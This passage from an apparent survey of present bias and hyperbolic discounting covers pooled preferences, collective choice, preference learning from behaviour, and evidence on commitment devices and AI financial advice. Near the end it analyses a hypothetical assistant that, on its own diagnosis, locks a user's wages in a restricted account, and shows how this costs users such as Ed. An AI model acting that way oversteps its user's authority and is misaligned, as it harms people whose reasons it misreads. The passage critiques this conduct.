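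Using median answers also avoids the problem. If people differ only in their discount rates, the same person is in the middle at every delay, so the median answers follow that person's exponential curve. Thaler's falling rates came from medians, so differences in patience alone don't explain them.

Averaging answers about different delays from today can mislead in this way, as can fitting one discount function to a whole sample. Averages can also imitate subadditive discounting, as Jackson and Yariv (2011) note in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. In the group above, the average discount factor is 0.895 for each single week, which compounds to 0.801 over two weeks, but the average is 0.810 when people are asked about both weeks at once. Dohmen and colleagues avoided this mistake by also classifying each participant separately.

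When Dohmen and colleagues and Halevy classified people individually, fewer than two in five discounted at a constant rate. The true share is probably higher, because careless answers can make an exponential person look inconsistent. But most of the others did not fit the hyperbolic model either. Even where some people have a present bias, pooling answers can exaggerate its size, as it may have done in Guiyang.

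### Groups that must choose together

A household or a committee has to settle on one plan, so the average may be its actual rule for choosing. Jackson and Yariv consider members who each discount at a constant rate and get the same enjoyment from shared consumption. If the group maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and at least two members with different rates have some weight, its discount rate must fall with delay. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's discount function is

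∫₀^1 δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t)

which is again a hyperbola. Jackson and Yariv call this present bias, although the curve falls smoothly and need not give extra weight to the present alone, as Laibson's β does.

The group could avoid the falling rate by using one intermediate discount factor, but it would then sometimes choose an option that every member likes less. Suppose the group in the table uses 0.895 and must choose between $179 in a week and a second offer of $80 now plus $100 in two weeks. The impatient members value the first offer at $143.20 and the second at $144. The patient members value them at $177.21 and $178.01. Everyone prefers the second offer, but the group would choose the first, because at a factor of 0.895 the first is worth $160.21 and the second $160.10.

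Jackson and Yariv's main theorem generalises the example. If a collective utility function is time consistent and never contradicts a unanimous preference, it must use one member's discount factor and give no weight to members with other factors. The theorem requires choices between plans that cover several dates, because for single payments, such as the $100 and the $110, an intermediate factor never contradicts a unanimous preference.

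The journal version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also covers a different problem with majority voting, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose three members have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 per period, and they vote on three plans that pay out over three periods. Plan A pays (100, 100, 100), plan B pays (101, 94, 106) and plan C pays (102, 94, 103). Two of the three members prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C.

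Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem assumes time invariance. A group can keep to its plans if each member's weight shrinks over time in proportion to her own discounting. In the example, the impatient half would have 11 percent of the weight by week ten. The group would then value the $110 at $106.7 and wait as planned. If the weights went back to one half each, the group would value it at $98.5 again and take the $100.

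Millner and Heal defend the shifting weights with a story about twins who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each twin half, and by 70 the impatient twin has spent much more of hers. If the planner then weighted the twins equally again, she would want to give some of the patient twin's savings to the impatient one. Millner and Heal think this transfer is often hard to justify, though constant weights may better describe decisions across generations, since different people make them.

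In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose for a group. Sixty participants in Los Angeles each made 38 choices that affected other people's pay but not their own. The researchers assigned discount factors to the group members and used these to calculate what each plan was worth to them. For example, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and a third received 80 cents whatever happened. The table shows one pair of choices.

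| | Earlier option, cents to each member | Later option, cents to each member | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 units now or 160 one period later | 105, 105, 80 | 32, 144, 80 | 290 or 256 |
| Both options one period later | 21, 95, 80 | 6, 130, 80 | 196 or 216 |

A participant who maximises the total takes the earlier option in the first row and the later one in the second. More than a third made these choices. Across all such pairs, Jackson and Yariv classified 75 percent of participants as present-biased and only one person as time consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, while the rest also gave some weight to equality.

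Nothing in this experiment was delayed, and the participants had nothing to gain, so temptation can't explain the reversals. The reversals came from trying to be fair or efficient when choosing for people who differ.

### Several discount rates within one person

A single brain may also combine several discount rates. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated an animal made up of many small learning processes, each with its own constant discount factor. Each process estimated how much reward would follow each situation, and the animal acted on the combined estimates. When the factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the simulated animal discounted hyperbolically.

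This worked only if each process kept its own estimates. Suppose a reward is ten steps away. If the processes pool their estimates at every step, each step halves the value, and the reward has a weight of about 0.001. If they keep separate estimates and combine them only when the animal chooses, the reward has a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, which matches the hyperbola.

In this case, the person herself reverses her preference. If the processes keep the same influence over her choices, she will plan to wait for the $110 and then take the $100 in week ten. An economist who fitted a hyperbola to her choices would describe her correctly, even though every process inside her discounts at a constant rate.

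The simulation shows that such a mechanism could work. Kurth-Nelson and Redish also cite brain imaging studies that suggest a range of discount factors within the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards. They propose testing the idea with very large sets of choices, because a finite mixture of exponentials differs slightly from a true hyperbola. Researchers once thought forgetting followed a hyperbola too, but later found that a sum of exponentials fitted better.

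### Models trained on pooled choices

A value learner trained on many users' choices, with no record of who made which, can acquire a present bias that none of them has. Suppose the users are the two halves of the group in the first table, and they sometimes make mistakes. Each picks the $110 with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d/10))

where d is how many dollars more it is worth to her than the $100. Models that learn from human comparisons commonly assume a rule of this form, in which people make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

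| Chance of picking the $110 | Near choice | Distant choice |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient users | 23% | 47% |
| Patient users | 71% | 69% |
| All choices pooled | 47% | 58% |

Neither kind of user reverses, because impatient users usually take the $100 in both choices and patient users usually wait for the $110. But a model that fits one score to each offer will rank the $100 first in the near choice and the $110 first in the distant one. If it acts on those scores, it will choose wrongly for patient users in the near choice and for impatient users in the distant one.

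The result depends on what the model learns from. If users made no mistakes, half would pick the $110 each time, so the model would learn a tie in both choices. If it learned from users' stated present values and minimised the squared error, it would predict the average values, whose ranking does reverse.

The method of pooling people's preferences can greatly change the result. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used survey data on the time and risk preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries to value the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon. Calculating a figure for each person and then averaging gave $30.5, while averaging the preferences first gave $5.4. The median person's figure was $7, and about 77 percent of people had figures below the $30.5 average. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to convert survey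 scores into discount rates by matching them to economists' answers. Under other assumptions, the ratio between the two results ranged from 2.7 to 195.

A learner that keeps users' choices separate still has to guess about a new user. If it gives her an even chance of being impatient or patient, it will value her offers at the group average and choose the $100 now but the $110 in the distant pair. Her own answers can correct this, but data from another thousand users would not. If she picks the $110 once in the near choice, the probability that she is patient rises from 50 to 75 percent. The expected value to her of the $110 in a week is then $103.80, which is more than $100, so the learner should wait on her behalf.

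## Which patterns a value learner should correct

A value learner that sees someone make the two choices in the running example could conclude that she really wants to wait, and start choosing the $110 for her. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. She reverses, because she is willing to wait a week when both rewards are distant but not when one is immediate.
2. The cause is an extra weight on the present.
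3. She disowns that weight, or a defensible standard rejects it.

If all three are true, the learner should infer what she wants from her distant choices and treat the near choice as a lapse.

The first premise is false under some rival explanations. Someone who discounts by interval length, or who misjudges how repeated reductions compound, can have a discount rate that falls with delay and still discount a week's wait equally whether it starts now or later. A group's average preference can also reverse even when no member's does. A learner that fits a curve to such data may estimate a β below 1 even though no individual has a reversal to correct.

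The second premise fails under other explanations. A person who doubts the payment, faces a trip to collect it or is short of cash does reverse her preference, but her distant choice is weak evidence of whether she should give up cash today. If distant weeks feel too short to her, her patient plan is the mistake, and the argument favors the wrong choice.

The table lists what each explanation predicts for a person choosing between single rewards when no other explanation applies. Most experiments have found a stronger effect for work than for money, and the column on effort and money shows whether each explanation predicts this.

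| Explanation | Static reversal over equal intervals | Dynamic reversal | Pattern in an atemporal mirror | Stronger for effort than money | What the learner should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | yes | yes | no | yes, if she can save or borrow | infer the long-run preference if she disowns the weight |
| Unknown hazard | yes | no | no | no | respect the choice and supply evidence about the risk |
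| Certainty weighting | yes | yes | no | no | make the later reward certain if possible, then ask again |
| Fixed cost | yes | yes, if the earlier reward is handed over on the day | no | no, stronger for money | count the cost as real, or remove it |
| Cash shortage | yes | yes, if she did not foresee it | no | no, stronger for money | respect the choice and look for cheaper credit |
| Interval effect | no | no | yes | no | ask about the interval that matters |
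| Perceived time | yes, if distant weeks feel shorter | yes | no, unless she compresses numbers too | no | show both waits at the same scale and don't assume the plan is right |
| Calculation error | no | no | yes | not tested | show the arithmetic, then ask again |
| Averaging | not in direct choices | no | no | no | model each user separately |

No single column identifies β, and several causes can act on the same person. A dynamic reversal doesn't prove present bias, because a fixed cost, a sudden bill or a misperceived wait can also produce one. The gap between effort and money is better evidence that present bias exists in a population, but a learner rarely has data on one user making comparable choices about both.

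### Four users with the same choices

Suppose four users of an assistant all take the $100 in the near choice and the $110 in the distant one.

- Ann has a β of 0.9 and no other discounting.
- Ben thinks that one payer in ten never pays later.
- Cara would have to make a trip to collect any later payment, and would give $12 to avoid it.
- Dan is short of money until payday, after which he will spend $10 a week more. Extra dollars lose value for him at the rate a = 0.01 in Noor's formula.

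A learner that accepts the argument for correction would choose the $110 for all of them in the near choice. Ann is $10 better off, judged by her own advance preference. Ben gets an expected $99 instead of $100, if his estimate is right. For Cara, the $110 is worth $98 after the nuisance of her trip. Dan loses most, because $110 after payday is worth only about as much to him as $92.50 today.

The learner can tell the users apart by changing one circumstance at a time and asking again. Ben would wait if a bank guaranteed the later payment, Cara would wait if both sums went straight into her account, and Dan would wait if the same offer came after payday. Ann would take the $100 in all three cases. Offering an interest-free loan would be a poor way to identify Dan, because Ann could also borrow $100 today, wait for the $110 and keep the difference.

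The learner has identified Ann only by elimination, so her choices may still have a cause that nobody tested. Ann could provide more direct evidence by asking the assistant to hold her to the $110, because Ben, Cara and Dan have no reason to ask for that. But someone who misperceives distant weeks might make the same request, and a present-biased person who does not foresee her reversal would not make it.

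### What behaviour leaves open

Even if the tests show that Ann gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, the learner still has to decide whether that weight is one of her preferences or an error in how she pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle this.

They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function specifies how valuable each action is to her in each situation. The planner is the procedure, biases included, that turns those values into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. In the extreme case, the planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

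At least three accounts therefore fit Ann's choices. She may want as much money as possible, but have a planner that overweights the present. She may value getting money immediately for its own sake and plan perfectly. Or she may want the opposite of everything she chose and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last account, even though it seems contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a reward function and planner. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner minimise instead of maximise makes the program only slightly longer. The account in which a person wants exactly what she does is among the simplest, because it requires little beyond a description of her behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify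 how strong each bias is and when it operates.

This last step is less secure than the rest, because Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are complex, and their measure of simplicity depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language. The basic ambiguity doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. Observing Ann in more situations can't remove it, because each account can include a planner that also fits the new behaviour.

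Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they go wrong, which no one can derive from observation alone. The third premise is one of these. A learner that assumes Ann's values do not depend on when she chooses will attribute her reversal to the planner, and can then estimate β. But the learner has already assumed that the weight is a bias, so its estimate is not evidence for that assumption.

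Even if the learner assumes Laibson's model, it may not be able to infer β from the data. An assistant could easily record when its user pays bills or files taxes, and people who leave these tasks until the deadline look like procrastinators. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, point out that these people may have been waiting for a convenient day. If the burden of a task varies from day to day, waiting is worthwhile while many days remain, so people become more likely to act as the deadline approaches whether or not they are present-biased.

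In one of their examples, two people have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has a β of 1, while the other has a β of 0.8, knows it, and faces a slightly different distribution of daily costs. Each has just over a 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if she has not paid already. Their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5 percent on every day.

Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. If the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, any β and δ can fit the data, given a suitable distribution of costs and benefits. The result holds both for people who fully foresee their bias and for people who don't foresee it at all. Analysts usually avoid the problem by assuming a particular distribution, but that assumption can determine the answer. In another example, the person is time consistent, and the analyst knows δ and the mean and spread of her payoffs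 but assumes the wrong shape for their distribution. Depending on the shape assumed, the estimate of β ranges from 0.56 to 0.82. The wrong shape that fits best gives 0.82, and it fits so closely that the analyst couldn't detect the error from the data.

It would help to ask the user each day how much she would pay to have someone else do the task immediately. In the same example, five days of answers give almost no information about β, but an analyst who already knows δ can estimate β closely from twenty days of answers.

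A learner that finds no bias in a user's revised plans also can't conclude that she has none. Strack and Taubinsky show that time inconsistency is even harder to reject than time consistency.

### Learners that allow for hyperbolic discounting

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behaviour. Most assume that people plan well apart from random slips and discount at a constant rate. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built an early learner that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd).

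Their learner is given the route a person takes to find lunch in a small simulated town. A naive hyperbolic discounter sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. A sophisticated one foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid going past the shop. From the route, the learner calculates the probability of different combinations of how much the person values each restaurant, their level of k, the amount of random error in their choices, and their beliefs about which restaurants are open.

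In one test, the person ate at the donut shop on two of three trips and took the long route to the café on the other. The learner gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A learner that assumed she was time-consistent inferred that she preferred donuts and had to treat the detour as a random error.

Evans and colleagues compared this answer with the judgments of 50 people. Of these, 54 percent, plus or minus 7 points, also thought she preferred the café, which is not clearly a majority. Even close agreement would show only that the learner reasons like an ordinary observer, and Armstrong and Mindermann would attribute that to shared normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority.

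The learner can also explain behavior only by the causes its designers included. It can represent a false belief that a restaurant is open, but not a shortage of cash or time. If a person stopped for a donut because she had a meeting in ten minutes, the learner would have to attribute the stop to temptation, a taste for donuts or random error.

Knowing the right discount function would not be enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise one step later for −16, and receive a benefit of 30 the step after that. She weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). At the outset, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16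 + 30/2 = −1. If she is naive, she buys the membership and then goes home.

Suppose a second naive person with the same discount function gets 1 from owning a membership, loses 1 by exercising and gains nothing afterwards. Like the first person, she values buying at 1 and exercising at −1, so the two behave the same way. Random errors would not distinguish them either if the errors depend on these values, as the usual models assume. But without discounting, the first person's best plan is to exercise, which is worth 13 in total, while the second person's is to buy the membership and never use it. This behaviour is therefore not enough to determine whether a learner that corrects for hyperbolic discounting should recommend exercise.

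Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity affects nearly every environment in which all courses of action eventually end. Suppose two discount functions give the next step different weights. Then for any true reward function, another reward function leads to the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. The learner may settle on the wrong reward function however much data it has.

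New situations can help here, unlike in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the learner already knows how its user plans. It could let both people choose in advance between a membership with one compulsory session and a membership that never admits them. Only the first person would choose the one with the session. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that narrows down the reward function this way, by observing people in several environments or under several discount factors. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments can be usable in a new environment, even if some ambiguity remains.

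A learner that assumes the wrong discount function can also misread the user's values. Suppose a user discounts by 5 percent a week and takes $100 now over $105 in a week, because the later sum is worth only $99.75 to her now. A learner that assumes 4 percent values the later sum at $100.80, so it must infer from her refusal that she gets less out of the later money. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that most natural methods need the correct discount rate to guarantee that acting on the learned reward serves the true one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that, for a wide class of methods, an arbitrarily small error in the rate can break the guarantee. These worst-case results do not show how large the errors would be for typical users.

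Researchers have responded by building more knowledge of human behaviour into the model or by learning the model from data (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the second approach, training a system on examples of imperfect behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. To build such examples for present bias, someone still has to decide whether a person who took the $100 "really" wanted the $110.

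Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, take the first approach. Their learner assumes that people look a limited number of steps ahead and that the number varies with the situation. It predicted 65 percent of people's moves in a simulated road crossing and 72 percent in a driving game, while a standard method predicted 55 and 63 percent. But the reward it learned was consistent with the standard method's, so more accurate predictions don't show that a learner has a better account of what people value.

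People may also still be learning how to get what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a learner that watches someone whose choices improve with experience. They prove that some methods can recover her preferences and that in other cases no guarantee is possible. This matters for reversals because, like the students in Halevy's first trial, a person may become more patient by learning that the experimenter pays.

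A learner that has correctly measured a user's β in one context should also be cautious about applying it in another. Kölle and Wenner compared decisions that affected only the participants with decisions that also affected others, and found no correlation between participants' present bias in the two contexts.

### When is the extra weight a bias?

The third premise needs a standard for judging between Ann's advance choice and her choice on the day. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed one in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). They imagine an earlier period in which the person has nothing to decide and gives all later periods equal weight, and judge her behaviour by what she would prefer then. In Laibson's model, this long-run criterion keeps δ and sets β to 1.

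In O'Donoghue and Rabin's best-known example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and will miss that week's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. With a β of 0.5, a naive person puts the report off on the first Saturday because missing next week's film counts as a loss of only 2.5 today, less than the 3 she would lose by missing this week's. She does the same on the next two Saturdays and misses the best film. By the long-run criterion, she loses 13 instead of 3.

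Even with her present bias, she would have preferred to write the report on the first Saturday if she had known she would otherwise write it on the last, since she discounts the later cost of 13 to 6.5. That makes the outcome easy to call a mistake. A sophisticated person foresees that she would keep delaying, and writes the report on the second Saturday at a cost of 5. The long-run criterion still counts this as a loss, even though on the first Saturday she knew exactly what would happen and preferred it.

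In that second case, the criterion favours the distant point of view, and no brother in Strotz's family was neutral enough to justify this. Its defenders can reply that immediacy doesn't favour either option when both are distant, and that some people ask to be held to their distant choices. The first point fails if the distant view has its own distortions, as when someone underestimates how tired she will be. The second supports the criterion only for the people who ask. At Berkeley, many did not ask, and few of those who did would pay to be held to their choices.

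Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid taking sides in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). By their standard, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the timing or wording of the choice. When Ann chooses between $100 in week ten and another sum in week eleven, the standard ranks the later sum higher if it is above $111.11, because she would choose it both in advance and on the day. It ranks the $100 higher if the later sum is below $100, because she would always take the $100. Between $100 and $111.11, her choices conflict and the standard does not rank the options.

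The $110 falls within that range, so the standard does not settle the case that prompted the argument for correction. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to disregard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This could justify correcting a calculation error. But Ann understands both the sums and the wait, so the analyst would need another reason to exclude her choice on the day. That reason would have to take the place of the long-run criterion. A learner can still use the standard to identify such unsettled cases, in which it should ask its user instead of choosing for her.

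*Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) raises a deeper objection. It argues that economists who correct for biases treat a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell and try to recover what that agent prefers, but that psychology gives no reason to think such an agent exists. If a diner picks cake or fruit depending on which comes first in the display, with perfect reasoning he would know what each contains but not which he should feel like eating. He may not have a stable underlying preference.

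The objection applies to value learners, since a reward function separated from its planner is an inner agent of this kind. It is strongest when the learned reward function is treated as what Ann "really" wants. But correcting a mistake of fact doesn't require an inner agent. Ben can use evidence that the payer is reliable, and someone who has miscalculated a return can use the right figure, whatever their preferences are. Holding Ann to a plan doesn't require an inner agent either, because she asked for it herself.

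Sugden has argued elsewhere for valuing people's opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. An assistant that followed this principle would keep both offers open until the day. That suits Ben, Cara and Dan, but not Ann if she has asked for the $100 offer to be withdrawn.

The obvious way to test the third premise is to ask Ann which of her preferences she endorses, though her answer may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A learner can reduce this problem by asking her both well in advance and on the day, and correcting only if she disowns the $100 both times. If she asks in advance to be held to the $110 and on the day asks to be released, she need not have made any factual mistake.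 Ann then has a better claim than the learner's designers to decide which request counts, even though her answer may depend on when they ask her.

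## AI assistants that nudge or commit their users

An assistant that can move its user's money can act on a diagnosis of present bias without asking which of her preferences should count. Suppose it sees her choose $100 now over $110 in a week and concludes that she is present-biased. On her next payday, it moves $100 of her wages into an account that pays her $110 a week later and allows no earlier withdrawal.

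If the user is Ann, whose β is 0.9 and who doesn't otherwise discount, the lock leaves her $10 better off by the preference she had in advance. But suppose the user is Ed, who took the $100 to pay a bill and has another bill due on payday. He has to borrow $100 for the week at 15 percent. When the $110 arrives, he repays $115, so the lock costs him $5.

### When a lock is worth the risk

If a user is like Ann with probability p and otherwise like Ed, the lock gains the user 10p − 5(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive when p is above one third. This assumes a return of 10 percent a week, which few accounts pay. In an ordinary savings account, Ed would lose nearly $15, and Ann would gain only if the money later bought her something better than it would have bought on payday. Ed may also be unable to find a lender. If he then misses the bill and ends up $50 worse off, p has to exceed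 five sixths for the lock to help on average, even with the 10 percent return.

The assistant could instead nudge, which means changing how it presents a choice while leaving every option open. It could lock the money by default and let the user cancel on payday. Suppose half of the users like Ann cancel, and one in ten of those like Ed fails to notice in time. Or it could ask a week ahead whether the user wants the lock. Suppose seven in ten users like Ann accept, nobody like Ed does, and the interruption is as bad for each user as losing $1. These rates are invented, but they show how the best action depends on the diagnosis and on how much users lose if it is wrong. The last three columns give the average gain per user in dollars.

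| Chance that the user is like Ann | Loss to Ed if locked in | Lock | Nudge | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $5 | −2.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 20% | $50 | −38.0 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| 60% | $5 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 60% | $50 | −14.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | $5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 90% | $50 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

Locking is best only when the user is probably like Ann and a mistake would do little harm. Explaining the offer helps neither Ann nor Ed, who both understand it. But if one user in five took the $100 because she misjudged what 10 percent a week is worth, showing users the sums gains $2 per user on average and risks almost nothing, so the assistant may as well do that first.

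A single choice about money rarely justifies a high p. In Halevy's tutorials, 8 of the 22 students whose lists showed present bias kept to their advance choices, so an assistant that locked up money for all 22 would have misjudged more than a third of them.

A wrong diagnosis could also reinforce itself. Ed starts the following week $5 poorer, which makes him more likely to take early money again. An assistant that ignores his bank balance will count that choice as further evidence of present bias. There seems to be no documented case of an AI assistant harming someone in this way, so this risk is an inference from the arithmetic.

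### Commitment as a remedy

The best evidence that commitment can help is a 13-month experiment with full-time data entry workers in an office in India, reported in *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015). On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. They earned the usual rate for each correct entry if they met it, and half that rate if they missed it. This contract never pays more than the usual one, so the obvious reason to choose it is to make oneself work harder. Workers chose it 36 percent of the time, and it raised their output by 6 percent, about as much as an 18 percent increase in the rate of pay.

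The researchers also varied which day of the week people were paid. Output was 8 percent higher on paydays than at the start of the weekly pay cycle. A constant discount rate would have to be about 4 percent a day to explain this. Workers whose output rose most towards payday were 49 percent more likely than the others to choose targets, and the targets raised their output by 28 percent. But choices between cash payments on different dates, the kind the assistant in the example relied on, were poor predictors of both the payday effect and the demand for targets.

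Workers were about as likely to set targets the evening before as on the morning itself, which doesn't fit the idea that distance from the work makes people more willing to bind themselves. After seeing the data, Kaur and colleagues suggested that workers waited to learn about network speed and delays on the way to work. Their evidence is that demand was higher the evening before when there was little such uncertainty.

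Assigning workers a target worked less well than offering them one. *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary of the same trial by the poverty research centre J-PAL, reports that earnings did not rise for workers assigned targets, because they missed the targets so often.

Even people who choose their own commitment may choose badly. *When Commitment Fails* describes a field experiment in which low-income clients could open a savings account and pick both the instalment plan and the penalty for breaking it. Average bank savings rose considerably, but 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan. An assistant that judged the account by average savings would count it as a success despite these defaults.

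### Commitment as evidence

If Ann asks the assistant to hold her to the $110, her request may be much weaker evidence than it seems that she knows about her present bias and disowns it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) reached this conclusion about commitment requests in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, after offering 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. The conditional offer attracted 64 percent of members when it required 8 visits, 49 percent for 12 and 32 percent for 16.

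Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 on condition that members visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted, and people who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. About half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer, although nobody needs to be held to both. Some members may have taken the contract for fewer visits because they expected to meet its terms anyway, but those who expected to go well over the limit were almost as likely to accept. The researchers conclude that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them.

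Telling gym members how often they had visited, and that people at their gym tended to overestimate how often they would go, made them more aware of their present bias but less likely to take a contract for more visits. This makes sense if people who know they skip the gym also know they may miss the target. The estimates imply a β of 0.55, while members behaved as if they expected it to be 0.84. Those who took the contracts lost the equivalent of $7.91 to $18.69 each on average, depending on the target. Many missed their target, and others put off their visits and then crowded too many into the last weeks. A fixed payment for every visit would have increased attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

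A better question for an assistant to ask, also from the gym experiment, is how much someone would give up for a larger reward per visit. If a member expects to go eight times, raising her reward by $1 per visit should be worth about $8 to her. Any amount above $8 that she would give up shows how much she values the push to go more often. On average, members valued an extra visit by their future selves at $1.78 to $3.00. People who seemed more aware of their bias gave higher values, but they were no more likely to take the contracts.

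The Indian workers' requests were more informative, perhaps because they could choose repeatedly. Many tried the targets early on, and the link between the payday effect and the choice of targets grew with experience. After two months, workers with a large payday effect were 20 percentage points more likely to choose a target than workers with a small effect. An assistant should therefore trust a commitment more if the user has tried and renewed it than if she accepts it the first time she sees it.

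### Who follows advice

An assistant that only gives advice leaves the decision to the user, but some users rely on advice more than others. In *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2022) asked 153 people to choose between food delivery vouchers for different dates, then told them that academic economists recommended the later voucher in every choice. After hearing this, 34 percent revised their choices, nearly always towards patience. Those who had expressed doubt about their own valuation were 16 percentage points (80 percent) more likely to revise than those who had not.

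This is useful if the doubt comes from a calculation error that an expert can correct. But the economists gave everyone the same advice without knowing anything about them. Enke and Graeber call advice a "double-edged sword" because it can prevent a mistake but can also lead someone to act against her own preferences. If Ed is unsure how to compare a bill today with $10 next week, he is more likely than a confident user to accept bad advice to wait.

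Studies of AI advice differ on how strongly people respond to it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave participants one of two different recommendations for investing a pension. Their choices moved substantially towards the advice, but this mainly changed how much risk they took and did not reliably improve returns for a given level of risk. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with a language model or another person, and neither conversation changed how much people gave. Perhaps, as the voucher experiment would suggest, people know how much they want to give but are unsure which investments suit them. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

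*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study of 64 people, is the closest published evidence on misdiagnosis. Advisers built on language models often matched human advisers at finding out what a client wanted, but struggled when the client's needs conflicted. When the models misread a client, their advice had little effect or directed the client towards unsuitable assets. Participants did not seem to notice. They trusted an extroverted adviser more and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an assistant has understood why she took the $100.

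Many people already use AI to help manage their money. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group press release that put the number at over 28 million adults. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), a research agenda, proposes that AI could identify individual biases and deliver targeted nudges at scale. Errors in identifying those biases would then affect people at the same scale.

### Assistants that help with plans

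Assistants have also helped people plan their work without restricting their later choices. Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set career goals with an AI coach, with a written questionnaire on the same topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Only the difference between the coach and no support was statistically significant.

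The coach did make people feel more accountable for their progress than the questionnaire, and people who felt accountable reported more progress. Feeling accountable may work as a mild commitment device that users can ignore without losing money. But participants rated their own progress, so those who felt accountable may have rated themselves more generously. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 543 people, found that guidance and feedback from a chatbot improved people's goals and plans but did not strengthen their commitment to the goals or their intention to act.

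### How patient are the models?

A language model that knows little about a user may fall back on its own tendencies. *EconEvals* (2025) tests this by telling models to choose "for a user" between $100 now and a larger sum up to five years later, and calculates the interest rate their choices imply. The prompt contains nothing about the user's finances, and no single rate could suit both Ann and Ed.

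Models tend to look more patient than people. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people from 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end. Several had a δ above 1, and Google's Gemini had a median β of 1.13, which gives extra weight to the future. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports k below 0.005, against about 0.013 for people. If k is a daily rate, $100 in 30 days is worth at least $87 now at the model rates and about $72 at the human rate.

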